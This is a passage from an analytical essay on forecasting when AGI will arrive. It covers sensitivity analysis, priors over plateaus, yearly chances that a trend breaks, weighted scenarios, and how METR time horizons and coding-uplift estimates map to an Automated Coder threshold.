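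Opinion has probably shifted since. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its forecast for progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to a decent amount faster, partly because AIs had become more useful for AI research. Genewein and colleagues note that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when obstacles will start to slow it. They recommend measuring it continuously. This seems right because the range for r is too wide for theory to settle the question.

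### When a causal model makes a forecast more certain

Whitfill's rule and Cotra's biological anchors are both causal models, but uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects their forecasts differently. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. An interval that wide would make Cotra's model useless for forecasting. It has no effect on Whitfill's forecast, because the observed growth of the time horizon already includes whatever algorithms contributed. If algorithms contributed more than people think, something else contributed less. Errors in the parameters therefore cancel out, and the model forecasts a continuation of the trend, as long as all the inputs keep growing as before.

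They stop cancelling when one input departs from its past trend, which is the situation the model is meant for. Suppose again that investment is flat and algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. A given gain then takes 1.8 times as long if algorithms improve twofold a year, and 1.2 times as long if they improve 37-fold. Even this wide range matters less than whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, which moved the figure from 1.6 to 3.3. A forecaster who ran thousands of simulations with different rates of algorithmic progress, but always assumed it was independent of compute, would get a narrow range of delays and a false sense of precision. The simulations have to vary the structure of the model as well as its numbers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes the related point that debates about when AGI will arrive and whether automated research will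 cause runaway progress depend heavily on software progress, which very few people understand well.

Simulations can also hide correlated errors. Cotra's smaller mistakes were all in the same direction as her large one. If a model draws each parameter independently, the errors partly cancel and the forecast comes out too narrow. When one belief, such as a general sense that AI research is slow, affects several parameters, their draws should be correlated.

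Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test influential models by attacking their main assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with what happens, as other fields do with climate and economic models. Readers can easily start the sensitivity analysis themselves. They can set each input to a low and then a high value that an informed critic would defend, changing the doubtful assumptions one at a time, and see how far the date moves. If the dates spread as widely as they would under plain extrapolation, the model has moved the uncertainty into its parameters without reducing it. The model may still be useful, because people can measure investment or coding uplift every few months, unlike the date of AGI.

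A causal model narrows a forecast when its inputs are visible in advance and someone has measured their effect separately from the trend. Companies order chips and start building data centres a year or more before they use them, so compute for the next year or two is much easier to predict than compute in 2032. A small test on the Llama and Qwen models has estimated the effect of training compute with algorithms held fixed. There is no comparable test of how much extra compute for experiments improves algorithms, or of how much AI researchers could achieve without it. These unmeasured effects account for much of the spread in dates for thresholds several years away, so the forecast should stay nearly as wide as the extrapolation until someone measures them.

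## Giving a slowdown or plateau a probability

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress to near zero, and a slowdown is a lasting but smaller fall. A forecaster who extends a trend without allowing for either has in effect given both a probability of zero. To avoid this, forecasters commonly spread probability over possible ceilings, assume a yearly chance that the trend breaks, count how often comparable trends have broken, or give weights to a few scenarios. The trend itself provides very few of the numbers these methods need, so each method depends on judgements that others might reasonably dispute.

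### A prior over the ceiling

Early measurements on an S-curve contain almost no information about its ceiling, so a forecast of the ceiling stays close to the forecaster's prior, which is the probability distribution they held before seeing the data.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that METR's time horizon has a ceiling somewhere in the next 15 doublings, with each doubling equally likely to contain it (these numbers are invented). Starting from 40 hours, 15 doublings reach about 650 working years. A working month of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away, so the chance that the ceiling is below it is 0.7 × 2.1 ÷ 15, or 10%. For a 250,000-hour project, which is 12.6 doublings away, the chance is 59%. If the forecaster spreads the same 70% over 30 doublings instead, the chances halve to 5% and 29%. The choice of range makes little difference to the forecast for month-long tasks but a large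 difference to the forecast for the project, and nobody has good evidence on whether 15 or 30 doublings is better.

A forecaster who starts with a bad prior will correct it only slowly as growth continues. If the horizon rises from 40 hours to 160 without slowing, the forecaster can rule out a ceiling in those two doublings, which lowers the chance of a ceiling below 250,000 hours from 59% to 55%.

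A prior is more useful if there is some reason to expect a ceiling at a particular level. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reports one possible reason, which is that some experts think language models work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and by filling in between examples they have seen. If so, AI could reach a level beyond which further progress would cost too much without a more flexible way of reasoning. Other researchers dispute this, and the theory doesn't predict how high that level is.

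Another candidate is a limit on how much reinforcement learning can add to a model. Developers first train a "base model" to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay that Vladimir Nesov published in 2025, describes an experiment that counted a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded. The models that had gone through reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them at some point between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggested that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If so, the ceiling for a trained model would be roughly what its base model can do in a few hundred tries.

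Nesov treated this as an open question and thought reinforcement learning might start to create new abilities once developers put more compute into it. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is hard to reconcile with such a low ceiling, though better base models may account for part of the improvement. A ceiling derived from a mechanism is at least easier to test than one derived from a curve, because people can check the mechanism before progress nears the ceiling.

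The early part of a trend can also come from unrepresentative cases. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a new technology whose first users are enthusiasts. If the wider public behaves differently, early sales don't help predict when sales will level off. AI has so far progressed fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check, so the ceiling for other work could be much lower than a prior based on those tasks would suggest.

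### A yearly chance that the trend breaks

The forecaster can avoid specifying a ceiling by assuming that the trend has some chance, p, of breaking in any given year. The chance that it is still intact after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly risk of a slowdown or plateau is 10%, the trend has a 66% chance of lasting four years and a 43% chance of lasting eight. Someone who is certain that an unbroken trend would reach AGI in four years should therefore put 34% of the probability on later dates or on "never". If the trend needs eight years, that share rises to 57%, so more distant thresholds need larger hedges even when the yearly risk is the same.

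The risk of a break also matters more for slower trends, because they take longer to reach a threshold. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the 250,000-hour project is 3.8 years away, and a trend with a 10% yearly risk of breaking has a 67% chance of lasting that long. With a doubling time of seven months, the project is 7.4 years away and the chance is 46%. Month-long tasks are so close that the same risk lowers their chance of arriving on schedule by only about 6%.

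One way to choose p is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n years, and every yearly risk seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it happens next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2). METR's trend has run for about seven years without a lasting slowdown, which gives a chance of 1/9, or 11%. Compute per dollar has grown steadily for six decades, which gives less than 2%. AI progress depends on both trends, but the estimate varies greatly with which one the forecaster counts.

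The rule also treats p as uncertain, which makes long survival more likely than a fixed rate does, because a trend that survives for several years was probably durable all along. After seven unbroken years, the rule gives a 67% chance of four more and a 50% chance of eight more. A fixed 10% chance of a break each year gives a 43% chance of eight more.

Alternatively, the forecaster can build p up from the probabilities of specific causes. 80,000 Hours cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the probability of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 stood at 25% in February 2025. Spread evenly over the remaining time, that is nearly 6% a year from one cause. An invasion would probably halt the supply of new AI chips while developers went on using the chips they had and governments rushed to build factories elsewhere, so it would not necessarily cause a plateau. The forecaster therefore has to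 say what happens after a break as well as how likely it is. If a break halves the pace halfway through a four-year wait, the wait becomes six years, whereas a plateau could make it endless.

The biggest weakness of assuming a constant yearly risk is that the real risk probably changes. If investment can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030, a break in the trend is less likely in 2027 than in 2031. Suppose the risk is 5% a year in 2027 and 2028, then 20% a year from 2029 to 2032. The trend then survives to the end of 2032 with probability 0.37, compared with 0.53 at a constant 10% a year. However, it is more likely to survive to the end of 2028 than at the constant rate.

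### Base rates from other technologies and from AI

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a set of similar cases. The cases must not have been chosen by their outcomes, and such a set is hard to find for technologies. Farmer and Lafond's sample leaves out the early stalls that matter most here. They dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies. Even if all 13 had stalled after a promising start, over a period of about twenty years, the stall rate would be only around 1% a year. This figure leaves out later stalls among the 53 technologies they kept. It also comes from technologies that mostly improved far more slowly than AI, without needing investment to more than double every year.

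How often AI progress has slowed depends on when one starts counting. 80,000 Hours recalls that in the early 2000s people regarded AI as dead, before researchers combined old ideas about neural networks with large amounts of data and computing power. The record since the 1950s includes long periods of disappointment, but none since deep learning took off around 2012. The recent period is more relevant, but it is short, and people chose to study it because it went well.

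Past reports of a stall provide a larger number of cases, and a forecaster can check how often they were right. At least three have appeared since late 2024, the first of them about pretraining. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators found it underwhelming and some declared that AI was hitting a wall. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, found that GPT-5 had scored on trend on several widely used tests. They cite research suggesting that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but less noticeable because so many models came out in between. At the end of 2025, people mocked the idea that it had been the "year of agents", but within months many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful.

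None of the three reports preceded a lasting slowdown. By Laplace's rule, the next such report would have a one in five chance of being right. This figure is rough because three cases from 14 months are hardly independent, and false alarms are easier to remember while progress is still fast. Still, it suggests that a forecaster should not give up on the trend because of one disappointing release. Negele and colleagues draw the same lesson and recommend judging progress by longer trends.

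### The pretraining slowdown of 2024

Both sides of the argument about plateaus use the reports about pretraining. In late 2024, journalists described disappointing results from the largest new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly intended one of these models to be GPT-5, and eventually released it as GPT-4.5. Many users saw little difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4, although Nesov estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 15 times as much compute.

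Meanwhile, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn an existing model, GPT-4o, into o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with PhDs in the relevant field, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing, but o1 got 70% right, about as many as the experts. Its accuracy on coding problems also kept rising as it spent more time reasoning, up to 100 times longer than normal. OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, three months later. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* concluded that longer reasoning contributed less than people had believed, which would mean that training contributed more.

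It isn't clear that pretraining had reached a plateau. 80,000 Hours points out that Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of trend on a combination of tests, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. If that is right, developers had slowed the growth of pretraining because reinforcement learning improved models more for the same money. Another possible explanation for the poor results of 2024 is that the extra text was of low quality, so the larger models learned more trivia without becoming much more capable. Either way, the episode was probably a pause, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a method is exhausted than a true plateau would be.

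If pretraining had in fact stalled, o1 would be an example of progress continuing after its main method stopped working, but we can't tell from one example how often a substitute turns up. 80,000 Hours argues that the timing was no accident, because researchers look for something new when they notice diminishing returns. But OpenAI was already working on o1 when the disappointing reports appeared, so the timing may have been partly luck. Dwarkesh Patel observed in his essay on AGI timelines (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that it took about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, although the method looks simple in hindsight. A forecaster who expects a substitute should therefore still allow for a gap of a year or two.

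The probability of a gap depends on what kind of advance AI needs to replace the current drivers of progress. New drivers have appeared every year or two, but 80,000 Hours notes that more fundamental advances, such as deep learning or the transformer (the design behind today's language models), come only about once a decade. If both kinds arrive at random at these average rates, the chance of going four years without one is about 7% for new drivers and 67% for fundamental advances. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs only more improvements like o1 can therefore treat a long stall as unlikely. One who thinks it needs something as new as deep learning should expect progress towards AGI to stall for a while, even if test scores keep rising.

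A forecaster can allow for substitutes by multiplying two probabilities. If the present methods have a 40% chance of running out by 2030, and there is a one-in-three chance that nothing replaces them in time, the chance of a stall is about 13%. (Both input numbers are invented.) This works only if the second probability takes into account the conditions under which the methods ran out. 80,000 Hours expects new drivers of progress to keep emerging as long as compute and research talent keep growing. But if the present methods run out because compute has stopped growing, researchers will be able to run fewer experiments to find replacements.

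### Weighted scenarios

Many institutions describe several futures without choosing between them. Hobbs and colleagues find that progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and deliberately assign no probabilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. A set of scenarios is enough for a government that wants to prepare for all of them, but a forecaster who wants an overall probability of AGI has to assign each scenario a probability and estimate the chance of AGI within it.

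All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2032 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Slowdown | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Plateau | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.45** |

Allowing for a slowdown or plateau lowers the forecast from 0.7 to 0.45. Most of the result depends on the top row. Doubling the chance of AGI in a plateau would add only 0.01 to the total, while moving 0.1 of probability from the continuing trend to the plateau would lower it by 0.065.

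An advantage of scenarios is that new evidence can change their weights. The forecaster first asks how probable the evidence would be in each scenario, which statisticians call its likelihood. Suppose progress stays on trend for two years, and the likelihoods of that are 0.9 if the trend continues, 0.3 in a slowdown and 0.1 in a plateau. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 0.45, 0.09 and 0.02. These add up to 0.56, and dividing by that total makes them sum to one again:

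| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood of two years on trend | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Slowdown | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Plateau | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

If the chances of AGI within each scenario stay the same, the overall probability rises from 0.45 to about 0.61. In practice, those chances would change too. A plateau that begins after two more years of progress leaves AI at a higher level, so AGI is more likely in that scenario than before. But if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it has two fewer years to arrive before 2032.

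The likelihoods also depend on when the slowdown or plateau is expected to start. If the forecaster expects it mainly around 2030, two good years before then are likely in every scenario. With likelihoods of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the same evidence raises the probability of AGI only to 0.47. Forecasters should therefore put a starting date in each scenario and write down the likelihoods before they see the evidence. Otherwise they can easily treat every year of good progress as strong evidence against a plateau that they did not expect until later.

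Scenarios can also go out of date. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI progress largely stops after 2025. That didn't happen, so a forecaster who uses the scenario in late 2026 should start the plateau from AI's current level of ability and reconsider how probable it is.

Published figures that look like probabilities sometimes measure something else. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. According to the result quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thinks that 23% of the panel will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. These are expected shares of a future vote, so an expert who is certain that progress will end up halfway between slow and moderate might still predict an even split between them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert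 AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the institute's report presented the shares as probabilities. It also argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. If that is right, the survey gave the experts no way to vote for a plateau, and the 28% can't be used as the probability of one.

80,000 Hours gives a 40% probability to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It adds that these probabilities can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. In the invented example, shifting 25 points from the continuing trend to the plateau would lower the chance of AGI by 2032 from 45% to 29%. That is a large change to make without new evidence, so a forecaster this unsure could report the overall probability as a range.

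### Whether the yearly chance of AGI falls after 2030

The yearly chance of AGI is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. This is different from the yearly chance that the trend breaks. Several forecasters expect the yearly chance of AGI to be high for the rest of this decade and then drop.

In a June 2025 essay, Patel summarized his AGI forecast as "this decade or bust". He argued that the growth in training compute behind the past decade's progress can't continue beyond 2030, because of limits on chips, power and money. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements, so "the yearly probability of AGI craters". He clarified that "bust" meant a lower probability per year. He also put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032, so he left plenty of probability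 for the years after 2030.

Nesov estimates how much growth in training compute could slow. The cost of a leading training system was growing 2.35-fold a year, which would take it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought $770 billion impossible unless AI had become a huge commercial success. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. On his figures, compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

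Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute has an 8% chance of bringing AGI if the earlier ones have not. Effective compute now grows about elevenfold a year, so the yearly chance is also about 8%. If investment stayed flat, effective compute would grow between 2.1-fold and 4.5-fold a year, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute, and the yearly chance would be roughly 3% to 5%. A constant 8% a year from the start of 2027 gives a median date in early 2035. If the rate falls to 3% after 2030, the median moves to late 2042. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 28% in both cases, so the slowdown lengthens the forecast's tail without changing its near-term probabilities.

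The drop would be steeper if AGI probably needs only a few more tenfold increases in compute. By 2030 AI would have passed most of the likely compute levels, and failure to reach AGI would be evidence that the requirement was much higher. The drop would be gentler if AGI depends mainly on an idea that researchers could find without much more compute.

Critics of the argument mostly accept that compute growth will slow, but dispute when and by how much. A commenter on Nesov's essay expected progress to lag behind compute by two or three years, because developers take time to learn how to use larger systems and to exhaust the experiments their existing chips allow. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter would therefore expect progress to become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032. Another commenter estimated that chip production and chip design would keep compute growing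 about 1.56-fold a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. In response to a related point about chip makers' profits, Nesov calculated that cutting them as far as possible would shorten the wait by less than three years.

The assumption that budgets stop growing looks less secure than it did in 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at around $100 billion a year, growing 5.5-fold a year so far in 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. If revenue reaches the trillions, companies could pay for systems that Nesov thought unaffordable. They would still have to obtain the chips and build the data centres, and more money can shorten those delays only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of a Meta data centre that will take four to five years.

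A more basic objection is that AI may make up for the missing compute and researchers. One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied to Patel that algorithmic progress will speed up once AI can do the work of the best programmers. An advance expected in 2032 might then arrive in 2028. If so, the yearly chance of AGI would rise towards the end of the decade, and would fall afterwards only if this automation had not happened.

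A forecaster should count an expected slowdown in compute growth only once. If a causal model already assumes slower compute growth after 2030, adding a slowdown scenario for the same reason, or raising the yearly risk of a break in the trend around 2030, would make the forecast later than the evidence justifies.

### The case that scaling will stall

An 80,000 Hours article presents what its author considers the strongest case against AGI by 2030. In this scenario, AI probably becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks, including much of mathematics and coding, but remains poor at long, ill-defined tasks that depend on a lot of context. Reinforcement learning works badly on these tasks because a program can't quickly check the answers, and the training data contains few examples of them. Yet they make up much of most professional jobs. Once AI had automated the checkable work, its revenue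 would stop growing, freely available models would catch up, and investors would have less reason to pay for larger systems. Progress would then slow for economic reasons, even if every scaling law still held.

In late 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI was moving "from the age of scaling to the age of research", because models generalise much worse than people do. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that it is contradictory to expect AGI soon and be excited about reinforcement learning. If AI were about to learn the way people do, he argued, companies would not need to build so many separate skills into it beforehand.

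Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, went much further and gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032. Bouchard's main argument is that AI learns too slowly. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional player needs at most 23 years, even on very generous assumptions, and so learns more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard argues that more compute can't make up the difference, because nobody has enough data for most human skills and many jobs change faster than such a system could relearn them. Bouchard also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

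One part of this case has since failed. Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and compute would change that. Less than a year later, an internal OpenAI model had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer could check. Bouchard's other arguments might still be right, but a probability below one in a thousand allows almost no chance of another such mistake. Someone who starts at 0.1% and sees evidence ten times more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't should still end up at only about 1%.

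Reinforcement learning has not visibly run out of room to scale up so far either, although it already uses most training compute. The slowdown may just come later, as it may for compute in general.

The results in mathematics are weaker evidence against the argument 80,000 Hours describes, because that argument predicts them. Evidence about less well-defined work is more relevant but mixed. METR found that AI was improving about as fast on the messier tasks in its suite as on the others. In January 2026 the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said that AI's work was impressive for a few sentences and then "all garbage". By May he was describing agents that did in hours or days work that had taken people with advanced degrees in finance weeks or months. However, 80,000 Hours' review of 2026 reports that AI still struggled to run a business.

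It helps to forecast these two plateaus separately. If scaling had already run out in 2025, the results of 2026 would have been extremely unlikely, so that scenario should now have almost no weight. But those results were likely if AI is going to stall once it has mastered checkable work. Suppose they had a probability of 0.8 if AI will go on to master all office work and 0.6 if it will stall at checkable work. A forecaster who began with equal weights on these two scenarios would now put 57% on the first and 43% on the second.

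## From a measured trend to AGI

Even if time horizons grow exactly as forecast, the predicted date for AGI can be wrong, because the forecaster must also judge what time horizon would amount to AGI. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites a rough calculation that AI systems of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days if researchers had used chess as the test. Some researchers regarded chess as a good proxy for progress towards AGI, but chess programs improved for decades without becoming able to do other work.

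Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart tend to imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the chart measures software tasks.

### What the test tasks leave out

In the spring of 2025, the best models completed hour-long software tasks about half the time. Ho asked why people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. The main obstacle was context, since an AI answering an email about a job or an earlier conversation would need to know what the two people had said to each other and what the writer wanted. METR's tasks mostly avoid this difficulty because they need little background knowledge.

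The tasks behind METR's original time horizons also don't involve other people. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, they mostly took people eight hours or less, and one person can often do a day's work alone. Projects that last months usually need colleagues, so one of METR's researchers has pointed out that the meaning of a three-year time horizon is unclear. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project unsupervised. METR had no tasks in which an AI and a person go back and forth, so its data could not show which meaning was right.

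The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects more broadly that problems with precise instructions and an automatic check, like METR's original tasks, tend to be easier than others. This is because someone already knows what a solution looks like, and developers can train AI directly on the check. Test scores may therefore overstate what AI can do when nobody has yet defined the problem. The essay allows for exceptions, such as famous open problems in mathematics, some of which AI has since solved.

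A commenter replied that METR had observed a regularity, much as researchers observe scaling laws, and that a regularity can hold without a theory to explain it. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, especially since METR found that AI improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others. But it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how far along the trend AGI lies.

Forecasting AGI from a measured trend depends on whether the gap between tests and real work is constant or growing. A METR researcher, commenting on Ho's essay, predicted that economically valuable tasks would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at a similar rate. If the gap is constant and the time horizon for real work is k times shorter than on tests, it reaches any given length log₂(k) doublings later.

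Estimates of k differ widely. Redwood Research estimates that the 50% time horizon is two or three times shorter for randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than for METR's suite, and sees no sign that this gap is growing quickly. At a doubling time of 4.4 months, the gap implies a delay of four to seven months. At 80% success, Naam's factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work, and a similar factor of 41 for Google's, imply a delay of nearly two years. These estimates don't contradict each other outright, because they use different success rates and Naam's depends on an extrapolation as well as on METR's measurements.

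Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation did. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if Naam is right, no fixed allowance for the delay will be enough. If real work improves at half the pace of the tests, each doubling on the tests adds another 4.4 months to the delay.

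Redwood's revised estimate is a reason to keep the range for k wide. Redwood had expected the time horizon for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times longer than on METR's suite, and now thinks the factor is around 20. Within software alone, the same AI's horizon varies by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the tasks. Outside software, the differences are larger. The METR researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

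### How reliable AI has to be

A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. According to the METR researcher, some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR's success curve can give a horizon for any success rate, s:

horizon at success rate s = h × [(1 − s) ÷ s]^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, which puts its 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds. Lengthening that to 12 hours would take 11 doublings, or four years at 4.4 months per doubling.

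The 20-second figure is not very reliable. METR's researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The four-year figure is more useful for showing how much the required reliability could matter than for estimating the delay.

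AGI may not need 99% reliability, because people don't have it. The professionals METR paid completed only about half of the hour-long tasks they attempted. Ho argues that this makes people look worse than they are, because many of the professionals lacked the right expertise or gave up early, which the payment scheme encouraged. It would be fairer to compare AI with experienced people doing their own jobs, where colleagues catch some of their mistakes.

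Longer horizons also don't reduce human work in proportion. The METR researcher expects that an AI needing half as many interventions will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. To work out how much time AI saves, someone would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and fixing the output.

### Whether any time horizon is long enough

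Even for coding alone, forecasters choose the threshold largely by judgement. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every 4.4 months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by seven months.

Time may also be the wrong unit for difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Calling Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard as Shannon's makes little sense. If long projects are difficult in such different ways, an AI could have a very long time horizon for one kind of project and a short one for another.

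The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, which is one reason its model allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. There is little data on how much easier, and according to the METR researcher, plausible values for this one parameter can put the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### Three measures of progress towards the Automated Coder

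In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and the leading AI developer's annual revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. Each measure needs its own threshold for an Automated Coder.

| Measure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Easier to measure than uplift, and closer to coding ability than revenue | The threshold may not be finite, and people disagree about the curve |
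| Coding uplift | The threshold is clearer, and the curve is closer to exponential | Harder to measure |
| Revenue | Has grown steadily with ability so far | Only indirectly related to coding, and the threshold is a guess |

The group gives the most weight to uplift. It expects uplift, like time horizons, to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but this matters much less for uplift because its threshold is finite and fairly near.

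The group fits a curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so extending both trends gives tenfold growth a year. The group expects this to slow, so it uses five- to sevenfold. At that pace, setting the revenue threshold three times too high or too low shifts the forecast date by seven or eight months. A company's revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to its models' ability, such as when it devotes more of its chips to serving customers or earns a higher margin. The group allows for these by intuition when it chooses the numbers.

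### Working through the uplift method

Kokotajlo's wait of 21 months came from a present uplift of 2x, a threshold of 20x and a five-month doubling time for (uplift − 1). The table keeps the threshold but changes the present uplift and the doubling time.

| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Doublings to 20x | Months if each takes 5 | Months if each takes 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's study | 8.9 | 44 | 31 |
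| 1.2x | High end of METR's study | 6.6 | 33 | 23 |
| 1.7x | Private estimate for AI research work as a whole | 4.8 | 24 | 17 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.25 | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 2.7 | 13 | 9 |

With a five-month doubling time, forecast dates range from September 2027 to April 2030, even among people who agree on the trend and the threshold.

The disagreement matters most when uplift is low. At 1.04x, an hour of coding takes about 58 minutes with AI, and at 1.2x it takes 50. Programmers' speed varies so much that a study could easily miss this difference, yet it moves the date by a year. The difference between 2x and 4x is much easier to notice and moves the date by only eight months.

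None of the available figures is very reliable. METR thinks its own result is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's 4x figure relies on staff estimates of their own speed, which the AI Futures Project suspects are too high. Epoch AI instead asked language models how long the code contributed by 41 OpenAI engineers would have taken without AI. By their estimates, on 8% of the days when an engineer contributed code in the second quarter of 2026, that day's code would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

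The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the 4x was for Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable, because the 1.25x is a median for 30 people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean.

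Suppose staff always report three times the real gain. Actual uplift then rose from 1.08x to 2x, and the doubling time is unaffected. If the exaggeration has grown, perhaps because enthusiasm has, the real doubling time is also longer than the surveys imply. Someone who believes that present uplift is 1.04x must reject the surveys almost entirely, which leaves little reason to believe in a 3.5-month doubling time. A simulation that draws present uplift and doubling time independently would include many such implausible combinations. A better simulation would first draw a bias for the surveys, then calculate both numbers from it.

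Uplift is closer to the Automated Coder than a test score is, but the gap between tests and real work can still affect it. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic relied heavily on tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included other companies' models. Brendan Halstead, another AI Futures forecaster, suggests that uplift could also slow down if AI's honesty and judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill, because engineers would have to spend their time checking work that AI produces very quickly.

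### Whether agreement between the measures is independent support

The three measures gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident. A fourth method gave a similar date. The group judged that events were moving at about 75% of the pace described in AI 2027, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the true figure was 60%.

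This agreement is some evidence for the dates, since the methods could have given very different ones. But the same people chose the parameters, including thresholds that nobody can yet check, and someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 may find values that produce that date more plausible. The group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased this way. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. All three measures also feed into the same model of compute and research, so a mistake in that model would shift every date in the same direction. The fourth method compares reality with a scenario that members of the group wrote.

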